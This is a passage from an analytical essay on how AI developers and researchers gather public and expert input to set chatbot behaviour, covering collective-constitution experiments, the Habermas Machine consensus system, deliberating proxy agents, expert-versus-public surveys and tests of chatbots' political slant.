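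The core set usually has four criteria per prompt. Language models, with human review, merge similar criteria and select the most highly rated ones that are compatible. For the basic income question, the core set includes the request for pros and cons but omits the request for a clear stance, with no record that anyone made it.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay." The core criteria require the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. This is a position on a value question, even if many people would endorse it, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs might want help explaining a different one. Another core criterion for the same prompt asks the model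 to avoid expressing personal opinions, so the selection process apparently treated the moral claim as neutral.

To test the two sets, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. Each participant ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a pool of 140. The answers were the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

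| Test on new rankings | Full set | Core set | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two answers one person prefers | a little over 60% | a little over 60% | 50% |
| Matching the order of two answers in the group's average ranking | 75% | 76% | 50% |

The lower figure for individuals is partly unavoidable because people disagree. If 65% of people prefer one answer to another, a score that favours the more popular answer will match only 65% of their choices. The predictions were also more reliable when the two scores were far apart.

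With about a quarter of the criteria, the core set therefore seems to predict the average ranking as well as the full set does. But this is a poor test of what the core set loses, because dropping a minority's criteria barely changes an average that the minority hardly influences. A fairer test would measure how well each set predicts the rankings of people whose criteria the selection process removed. The full data are public, so outsiders could run this test, and the researchers encourage them to experiment with other weights.

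Hitzig and colleagues warn against treating the score as a general measure of quality. Training a model to maximise it could produce long answers that satisfy each criterion only superficially, and could lead the model to reproduce the participants' prejudices.

### Where expert judgment came in

Neither company gave experts a separate vote. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers, who are experts in AI but not necessarily in the subjects of the principles, had special influence because they chose the starting statements, decided which ones a model could follow and merged similar ones. At OpenAI, staff weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and practical constraints, and the company said that more consequential changes would need further expert input.

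Konya and colleagues divide questions more clearly between the public and specialists. They argue that someone who ranks chatbot answers about a health crisis is expressing both a value, such as that the user should survive, and a prediction about which answer would help. A layperson may be wrong about the prediction, so they asked the public what a chatbot should achieve and mental health specialists which rules would achieve it. A developer could similarly weight groups differently on the value and factual premises of a policy question.

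About 300 Americans first discussed what they wanted from a chatbot that answers mental health questions. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support, and seven specialists refined them. Another 300 or so people then voted on the objectives. The researchers kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic or political group they examined. Average support for the final sets was between 96% and 98%.

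The seven specialists then helped write and refine between 9 and 27 rules for each type of question. They judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. If four of the seven thought a rule would help and one thought it would hurt, the rule scored (4 − 1)/7 = 0.43 for that objective. Each rule's average score across all the objectives was between 0.13 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. A low average may only show that a rule serves a few of the objectives, but it means the near-unanimous support for the objectives doesn't carry over to the rules.

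GPT-4o then graded 65 chatbot answers by these rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the specialists' judgments of how well the answers served the objectives. This is good evidence that a model can apply expert rules, though the sample is small. It is weaker evidence that the answers reflect what the public wants, because the specialists had also refined the objectives. Rules that serve one objective can work against another, so balancing them still requires value judgments, such as how much privacy to give up for a better chance of preventing a suicide.

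### When the company keeps the final say

Both developers say they shouldn't decide alone how their models behave. OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and that public input matters because a model's defaults are powerful. The company wrote in 2026 that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make, so better technology wouldn't remove the need for public input. Huang and colleagues draw on Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the results of a fair procedure. They regard their method as one such procedure because every participant could propose statements and vote.

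OpenAI does not treat its survey as binding because participants judged single conversations. A political message tailored to one voter may look harmless, and someone who ranks it highly has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote on policy. It also means the survey was poorly suited to the questions on which the public and the company disagreed. OpenAI could have asked people about the wider risk directly.

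Critics reply that developers keep their power after consulting the public. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that OpenAI retains final authority, and argues that fundamental values remain largely the company's own choice. The documented results support this. OpenAI adopted a change on political content that clarified a rule without changing its principle, but did not adopt the proposal that went against its policy on targeting. The record doesn't show whether the survey ever led OpenAI to do something it would otherwise have opposed.

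AI developers can be justified in keeping the final say. Many participants wanted tailored political content, but the voters it would target also have a stake, and a thousand survey respondents have no authority to decide for them. The respondents weren't elected, and nobody outside the companies chose them. Governments also consult people without promising to follow the results, but voters can remove a government that ignores them. A dissatisfied user can only switch to another chatbot, and people affected by someone else's use of a chatbot don't have even that option.

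The companies also decide what to ask about. Participants could say how a chatbot should discuss politics, but not whether the company should release it or who should profit from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such decisions and could distract from them. They also say they avoided claiming that their participants represented the will of the US public. The participants' instructions were more ambitious, promising them a part in "the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab."

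These consultations still have advantages over deciding in private. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the scattered choices of crowdworkers. Both companies released their data, so critics can check how the researchers turned opinions into rules. OpenAI also gave reasons for rejecting proposals, which the public can use to argue back, as Delphi's crowdworkers could not.

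A company could make its consultation more legitimate by letting participants vote on the final wording, as Konya and colleagues did with their objectives. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants, and that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. A company could also commit in advance to adopting any proposal with a certain level of support, at least on matters such as tone, where a bad decision would be easy to reverse. Without such a commitment, a chatbot explaining its rules could accurately say that the company had consulted the public, but not that the public had chosen the rules.

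## The Habermas Machine and statements that disagreeing people accept

Anthropic's public constitution left out principles that either of its two groups of voters disliked. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead trained language models to read people's conflicting opinions and draft a statement that all of them would endorse. An advisory system could use the same approach on a contested question. If a user asked whether the law should require driverless cars to run in energy-saving mode, the system would offer a position that both sides might accept, for example that new cars should start in the mode and drivers may switch it off, rather than average the two sides' views or report how they split.

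### How the first system chose a statement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the Habermas Machine. The researchers put 3,211 people in the UK into 746 small groups and gave them questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each person wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 16 candidate statements from the group's paragraphs. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, using only that person's own paragraph. A formula combined these predictions into one score for each candidate, and the group saw the one with the highest score. The researchers then used people's ratings of the statements to retrain both models.

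Like jury learning, the Habermas Machine predicts individual judgments. But the people whose views it predicted could read the statement and reject it, whereas the jurors in jury learning never see the result.

The formula comes from welfare economics. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted levels of agreement of the *n* people in the group,

group score = [(*u*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*))

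The number *α* sets how much the score penalises inequality. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, often called the utilitarian rule. At 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric average replaces it. As *α* grows without limit, the score approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues associate this extreme with Rawls, who argued for judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off.

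The choice of *α* can change which statement wins. Suppose four members of a group want the law to require the energy-saving mode and one opposes the requirement. The model predicts each member's agreement with three candidate statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Candidate statement | Each of the four supporters | The opponent | Average | Geometric average | Lowest |
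|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law should require the mode on every trip | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2 |
| New cars should start in the mode, and drivers may switch it off | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Carmakers should publish how much energy the mode saves | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The average selects the first statement, although the opponent rejects it. The geometric average selects the second. A rule that protects the least satisfied person selects the third, which everyone mildly likes but which doesn't settle what the law should require.

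The choice of rule made no reliable difference when Bakker and colleagues tried all three on new groups. None did best by its own standard, and the only clear difference was that statements chosen for their average agreement had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen for their minimum. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised agreement among dissenters, which left little for the other rules to add. The 16 candidates may also have been too similar, or the predictions too rough, for the rule to matter. A developer therefore can't assume that a system protects minorities just because its formula is meant to.

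### From ratings to rankings

The second version is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), published in Science. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The procedure takes about 15 minutes for each question:

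1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The machine repeats these steps to produce several winners. The members rank them, and the same voting rule selects one.
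5. Each member privately criticises the selected statement. The machine drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
6. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, as in Condorcet's paradox, the winner depends on the sizes of the majorities. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful because a language model tends to produce many of them.

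*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, explains that ratings require the designer to assume one person's 6 means the same as another's, and that they reward exaggeration. In the example, the opponent could claim a 1 for the first statement and a 7 for the second. The statements' averages would then be 5.8 and 6.2, so the second would win. With rankings, the opponent couldn't change the winner by exaggerating, because the four supporters would still rank the first statement on top.

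But rankings also don't measure how strongly people feel. The first statement wins four to one, even though its opponent strongly dislikes it and its supporters would have lost little by accepting the second. Under the Schulze method, a statement that more than half the group ranks first always wins, so the minority has to rely on the drafting and the round of criticism.

### What happened in the experiments

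The 2022 system did fairly well at finding agreement. About half of the questions divided the group at the start. On 41% of these, at least one of the system's statements got some agreement from every member, compared with 34% for the same language model without the extra training. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, although the members hadn't written their opinions as compromises.

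Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group by sometimes leaving out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. This is good evidence that the system was using what people had written rather than producing text that anyone would like.

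The experiments with the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the rest of the group. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for those statements being longer. But the mediators weren't professionals, and the groups had no chance to criticise either statement. Tessler and colleagues see the machine's main advantage as speed and scale, since it can write a statement in seconds rather than the minutes a person needs.

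The criticisms seem to have helped. Participants chose the revised statement over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have done so only because they had put effort into the process, so the researchers ran a further test in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In another experiment, participants read one another's opinions but no group statement, and agreement didn't change. Views also converged when a human mediator had written the winning statement,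 so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

Less division is not necessarily an improvement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. People may have moved towards the majority because they heard better arguments or because they were uncomfortable being outnumbered. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, though participants wrote in private, which should have reduced social pressure.

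Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. A developer who used these opinions as a reference point would get a different figure for prisons depending on whether the survey came before or after the deliberation.

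Participants never spoke to one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The lack of conversation matters most for groups that have to live with one another after the decision, such as neighbours, and less for a developer who only wants to know which positions people could accept.

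### How much of the minority's view survives

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used a program that places each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They worked out which mix of majority and minority opinions came closest to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the criticisms.

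The Moral Machine average gives an honest minority less than its share of contested decisions. The figure here looks much better, but it measures influence on the wording of a statement rather than decisions won. A minority can have a weight of 0.36 in the wording and still lose on the point it cares about. The measurement is also rough, since a text's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people had reported.

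An example from Bakker and colleagues shows how this can happen. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed the ban, and the fourth wanted one both at home and in public places. The system's statement supported a ban in public places but rejected one in the home. The three opponents rated it 5, 7 and 7, and the fourth person rated it 3. The average of 5.5 is high, and the statement includes the public ban the fourth person wanted, but it sides with the majority on the question the group was discussing.

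### Agents that deliberate for people

A mediator still needs people to write opinions and criticisms for every question. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested AI agents that take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews a person, then argues for their views in a discussion with other people's agents. A separate model drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion. In the main experiments, the policy divided a budget between four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, these included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

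The researchers first ran 5,947 deliberations in which language models also played the people. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives 25 to each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

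Each agent had randomly chosen instructions about how to behave. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, though exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did those that ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than on any of the other four models tested. Telling an agent to rely more on logic and less on personal stories made no significant difference.

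Every agent could send one message per round, but messages could vary from about 5 to 100 words, and longer ones pulled the budget towards the sender's preferences. People with wordier agents therefore counted for more, although nobody had decided that they should and the one-message rule appears to give each person equal weight. Someone who reads only the final budget couldn't detect the unequal weighting.

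Some of the extra influence might be deserved, since a longer message can contain more reasons and a person who has thought hard about an issue may have more to say. But the researchers assigned the lengths at random, so the wordier agents didn't represent people who knew or cared more. The Habermas Machine could have a similar problem, since its participants can write anything from 10 to 200 words. A developer could limit the length of messages, or give the drafting model each person's preferences in the same short format. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets but haven't tested them.

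They then recruited 746 people in the United States, each of whom tried three processes. In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents. In the second, an agent debated for them, and in the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Participants rated the three processes 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on average on a ten-point scale. Anthis and colleagues report that the second process closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

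The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The 68% fits the questionnaire participants filled in after each process, where agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above. When participants compared all three processes at the end, the figures were 0.33 and 0.57, so agents recovered 58% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. In the ratings participants gave during the discussions, agents recovered only 40%.

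"Direct discussion" also meant a discussion with machines, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a meeting of people. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked which they would prefer. The fairness figure is also limited because people rated how fair the process seemed to them, and they couldn't see whether another agent had gained influence by writing more.

People with less cooperative agents also liked being represented by an agent more. If users can choose how their agents behave, many may choose assertive ones, and people with polite agents would lose influence. One participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled." Participants can also try to manipulate the drafting model directly to redirect the consensus it writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines how the success of these attempts varies with the balance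 of opinion and the rhetoric used.

### Settling conflicts by argument

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes a moral adviser for machines that uses norms and formal argument to reach agreements among stakeholders. Writing more would not help a stakeholder, because the adviser doesn't count words or people. A machine may have to act before anyone can be consulted, so each stakeholder has a software stand-in with a set of norms. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the adviser first checks whether the relations between the stakeholders' arguments already resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms. Only if that also fails does it use rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation.

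Suppose a driver asks her car to switch off its energy-saving mode on a residential street because she is late. The residents' stand-in objects that faster driving would fill the street with exhaust fumes. The manufacturer's stand-in replies that the car is electric and has no exhaust. In formal argumentation, an argument stands if every objection to it is defeated. Nothing defeats the manufacturer's reply, so the residents' objection fails and the driver's request stands, no matter how many residents there are.

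Combining norms helps when each stakeholder's norms settle only part of a question. The residents' norms might allow faster driving in a medical emergency without defining one, while a hospital's norms count a passenger in labour as an emergency. Together they permit the driver to switch off the mode, though neither does alone.

If the residents object to noise instead, and the driver values her time more than quiet, neither argument defeats the other. The adviser then needs a priority rule, such as putting residents first at night, which gives one side all the weight and the other none. Someone therefore still has to choose the weights in such conflicts, although anyone can read the rule and object to it.

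Jiminy is easier to inspect than the Habermas Machine because it can show which argument defeated which. But someone has to translate people's views into formal norms first, and a stakeholder whose best argument is left out will lose unfairly. Jiminy also doesn't require anyone to endorse the result, so the residents could lose the argument about exhaust fumes and still think that the car should slow down.

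### Statements that are vague or false

A statement may win everyone's support because it commits them to very little, as the third candidate in the energy-saving example did. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." Anthis and colleagues had a related problem when they first asked their agents to write policies in ordinary language. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

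The evidence from small groups is more encouraging. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also replies that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement, such as that the group agrees on one point but not on another. On this view, people need only accept a statement for the discussion, without believing it deeply. This is a good reply if the group will negotiate or vote afterwards, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know whether the law should require the energy-saving mode.

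A developer could test for vagueness by asking people what they think a statement implies. Suppose everyone endorses "Cars should save energy where this is reasonable." If supporters and opponents of the law each think the statement supports their side, they agree on its wording but not on what it implies.

For larger groups, the essay suggests working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. People could check the statements at every stage. But an objection that one person in ten holds might be dropped at most tables and never reach the final statement, so someone would need to record what was left out.

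The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a statement can also be false even though everyone accepts it. If everyone in a group believed that a car's energy-saving mode saves 40% of its energy when it really saves 10%, they might unanimously endorse a law based on the wrong figure. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to ill-informed statements, but reply that other democratic processes share this weakness. Citizens' assemblies reduce it by hearing from experts, a stage that the researchers' virtual assembly left out. The comparison therefore supports adding expert evidence to the process, but doesn't justify trusting a statement produced without it. An AI assistant could also give participants reliable information before they write, though the essay warns that the assistant might steer them towards a particular conclusion.

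A consensus statement can hide dissent even when it is clear and accurate. Bakker and colleagues warn that people could present one as unanimous when it isn't. In their example about speed limits, the statement begins, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," although one of the three people had argued for lower limits. A chatbot that used this statement would also need to tell the user that one person disagreed.

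## Where experts and the public answer the same question differently

Researchers have put the same questions to experts and laypeople separately, so a developer can see how much the choice of reference group matters. The two groups give similar forecasts of whether AI systems will have subjective experience, but they often differ widely on economic policy.

### Forecasts of subjective experience in AI

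*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults. Under the survey's definition, a being has subjective experience if it experiences things from one viewpoint of its own, for instance by perceiving its surroundings or feeling pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

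| Date | Researchers: median | Mean | Standard deviation | Public: median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already (2024) | 1% | 12% | 22 | 5% | 16% | 24 |
| By 2034 | 25% | 34% | 32 | 30% | 36% | 32 |
| By 2100 | 70% | 61% | 34 | 60% | 58% | 36 |

Other respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a certain level. In both groups, the median answer was 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, it was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public.

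Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between experts' and the public's overall forecasts of when AI systems will have subjective experience, although the public gave a higher median chance that they never will (25%, against 10% for experts). At the high end of the forecasts, the question's wording seems to have mattered more than expertise. The public's median forecast was 60% by 2100 in one version and 90% by 2075 in the other, which had no "never" option.

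People within each group disagreed widely. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. The standard deviation for 2100 was larger than that in both groups, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The two groups' means for that date were less than four points apart. Knowing that someone is an AI researcher therefore barely helps to predict what she expects.

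### Whether AI researchers are the relevant experts

AI researchers know more than most people about what future systems will be able to do. Whether any of those abilities would come with subjective experience is a question for philosophers of mind and neuroscientists. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that these specialists have theories that technical researchers may lack, but the specialists disagree with one another about what subjective experience is and how to detect it.

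The survey suggests that the two groups make similar forecasts about AI subjective experience for different reasons. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers didn't think any task on the list required it. A layperson might expect AI to have subjective experience because she expects AI judges, while a researcher who also expects AI judges would need some other reason to expect it.

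The question is factual, but its answer may never become known, so a developer can't settle the matter by checking which group has been right before. The median estimate in both groups was only a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had experiences. Dreksler and colleagues think the forecasts are more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting what will happen.

The low response rate is another reason for caution, since only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. The invitations mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so it is less likely that people joined because they had strong views on subjective experience. But the respondents may still differ from their colleagues in other ways.

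### Three answers from one survey

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any AI system has subjective experience.

The chatbot could say, "AI researchers put the chance at about 1%." This is short and correctly conveys that most of them thought it very unlikely, but it hides a large minority who gave higher figures. Half of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 23% to bring the mean up to 12%. A user might also assume that these researchers are experts on consciousness.

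An AI system could give a pooled figure, such as "Experts and the public together put the chance at about 14%." Linear pooling gives this figure if both groups get equal weight. The weights hardly matter here, since any choice would give a figure between 12% and 16%. Averaging the two medians instead would give 3%. The pooled figure includes the people who take the possibility seriously, but it hides that most respondents gave a much lower number. It also looks like an estimate of the truth, although neither group has shown any skill at answering this question.

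A distributional answer would be longer: "In a survey from May 2024, half of the AI researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and half of US adults put it at 5% or less. Some people in both groups gave much higher figures. AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and AI systems have changed since then." This gives the user a much better idea of how uncertain people are. But it leaves out their reasons, and reporting on only two groups may suggest that only their opinions matter. It would still be reasonable to prefer this answer, because the shorter ones are easy to mistake for findings about AI systems.

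### Similar forecasts, different policies

The choice between the groups matters more if the user asks what the law should be. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were evenly split. Most of the public (85%) and most researchers (68%) wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now, though the question didn't specify the risks.

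The groups' forecasts were too similar to explain much of this. The groups also roughly agreed on how confident people should be that a system has experiences before giving it moral consideration (medians of 67% for the public and 65% for researchers). But 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, compared with 46% of researchers.

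Researchers may be less worried because they know more about the technology. They also have a stake, since a ban would restrict their field. The survey can't separate these explanations, so a developer who adopted the researchers' policy views as expert opinion might be giving extra weight to an interest group.

### Economists and the American public

Economists and the public disagree about much more than policy. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared the views of a panel of 41 economists at leading US universities with those of representative samples of about 1,000 American households. (Zingales belonged to the panel and directed the initiative that ran it.) Across 19 statements, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points.

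| Statement, shortened | Economists who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than standards for cars | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92% | 46% |
| The stimulus did more good than it cost | 53% | 43% |
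| Chief executives are overpaid | 39% | 67% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 51% | 56% |

Some of the gap comes from uncertainty among the economists. Only 9% of them denied that chief executives are overpaid, and 52% were uncertain or had no opinion. Sapienza and Zingales also simplified the statements for the public. On the statement with the largest gap, the public was apparently asked about a tax on gasoline, while the economists were asked about a tax on the carbon content of fuels.

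Economists and the public tended to be furthest apart where economists agreed most with one another, although the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. To test whether the public simply doesn't know what economists know, Sapienza and Zingales told a new sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on three of the statements. Agreement rose from 23% to 26% on the carbon tax and from 46% to 51% on NAFTA, but fell from 55% to 42% on the statement that stock prices are hard to predict.

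A single sentence in a telephone survey can't explain much, so better information might persuade more people. But the result suggests that a chatbot wouldn't change many minds just by reporting what economists think.

A newer comparison, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, found an average gap of 25 points on ten statements between the same panel, again with 41 members, and 100 members of the public. The gap was largest for a law against excessive prices during market shocks, which 7% of the economists with an opinion thought would serve the economy well, compared with 80% of the public. But nearly everyone in both groups wanted governments to secure supplies of semiconductors, so when economists agree with each other, the public doesn't always disagree with them.

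The lower average doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. The two studies used different statements, and the newer one left out people without an opinion, whereas Sapienza and Zingales counted them as not agreeing. The public sample was also small and young.

### Experts for the facts, the public for the values

An advisory system could take its factual premises about economic policy from experts and its values from the public, then derive a conclusion from both, much as Konya and colleagues did on mental health.

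Suppose a government wants to cut emissions from cars, either by taxing fuel or by requiring carmakers to sell more efficient models. Economists estimate that the efficiency standards would cost the average household $150 a year through higher car prices. They estimate that the tax would cost it $100 a year through changes such as trips not taken, plus $200 in tax payments, which the government would return by lowering other taxes. The public says it wants whichever policy costs households less. The AI system therefore recommends the tax, because its cost after the $200 is returned is $100, compared with $150 for the standards.

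Now consider a driver who doubts that the government would return the money. If *p* is the probability that it does, her expected cost under the tax is

expected cost = $100 + (1 − *p*) × $200

The tax's expected cost to her is below $150 only if *p* is above 75%. If she thinks *p* is 50%, she expects the tax to cost her $200 and prefers the standards. She accepts the economists' cost estimates and has the same aim as everyone else.

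These figures are invented, but Sapienza and Zingales found the same kind of doubt. They asked people who favoured the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting other taxes. Only 17% said yes. Of the rest, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts. Most of the public (70%) already expected the standards to raise car prices. Members of the public who trusted the government more were also more likely to support the tax, but this was not true of the economists.

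Economists have no obvious advantage in predicting whether a government will keep its promise, even though that is a factual question. A developer who deferred to them on every factual premise would treat their assumption about politics as part of their expertise. It would be better to ask economists what the tax would cost with and without the refund, and to ask someone else how likely the refund is.

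### Values inside expert judgments

Splitting the factual premises into smaller ones doesn't remove every value judgment from them. Suppose a trade agreement gives 10 people $100 each and costs 90 others $5 each. The net gain is $1,000 − $450 = $550, or $5.50 per person, so people are better off on average even though nine out of ten are worse off. The arithmetic is factual, but using the average to decide whether the agreement was good for the country assumes that a dollar matters equally whoever gets it.

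Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists are used to adding up everyone's gains and losses, while other people are more likely to answer from their own position. When they surveyed people who thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20% gave as their reason that they were worse off themselves. However, the gap between economists and the public wasn't significantly larger on statements explicitly about averages, so this can't be the general explanation.

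Experts also have to decide how much evidence they need before they call a policy cheaper or safer, and the answer reasonably depends on how bad a mistake would be. An economist who worries most about climate change might accept weaker evidence for a tax than one who worries most about low-income drivers.

This objection shows that the division between facts and values is rough, but it doesn't show that economists' answers mainly reflect their politics. When Sapienza and Zingales compared the economists with members of the public who had similar political attitudes and trust in markets, the gap shrank only from 35 points to 30. A few survey questions can't capture all of a person's values, but one would expect a larger drop if politics were the main influence on economists' answers.

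The proposal works best if the experts' answers include their assumptions. A chatbot could say that nearly all the economists on the panel considered a carbon tax the cheaper policy, that their answer may depend on the government returning the money, and that "cheaper" means the total cost rather than the cost to any particular driver. Someone who distrusts the government could then see which part of the argument she rejects.

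### How chatbots answer political questions

Most chatbots come with no statement of whose opinion their political answers follow, so researchers and journalists have to test them from outside. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and counted how often each model's answers contained arguments from only one side. Business Today gives the full results for four of them.

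| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were exclusively left-leaning, as were 50% of those from Arya, which the platform Gab promotes as built on conservative principles. GPT-5.5 gave only one right-leaning answer. If one answer is 3% of the total, there were only about 30 questions, so these percentages are fairly rough.

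GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, although Gallup has found majority support for it in the United States for decades. Measured against majority opinion, these answers are clearly one-sided, but that doesn't make them wrong, since the question is about values. Gemini's habit of presenting both sides has drawbacks too. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which was that doing so could strengthen the economy.

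In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models without knowing which model had written them. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

### Six models and eight Swedish parties

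*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, had different results. The researchers gave six models writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing an essay or a social media post, and asked for neutral, positive and negative versions of each text, which produced about 148,000 texts. Another language model rated each one from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it).

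For 97 of the proposals, the researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, on the same scale but without a zero. They measured how far each model was from each party:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position| over the 97 proposals

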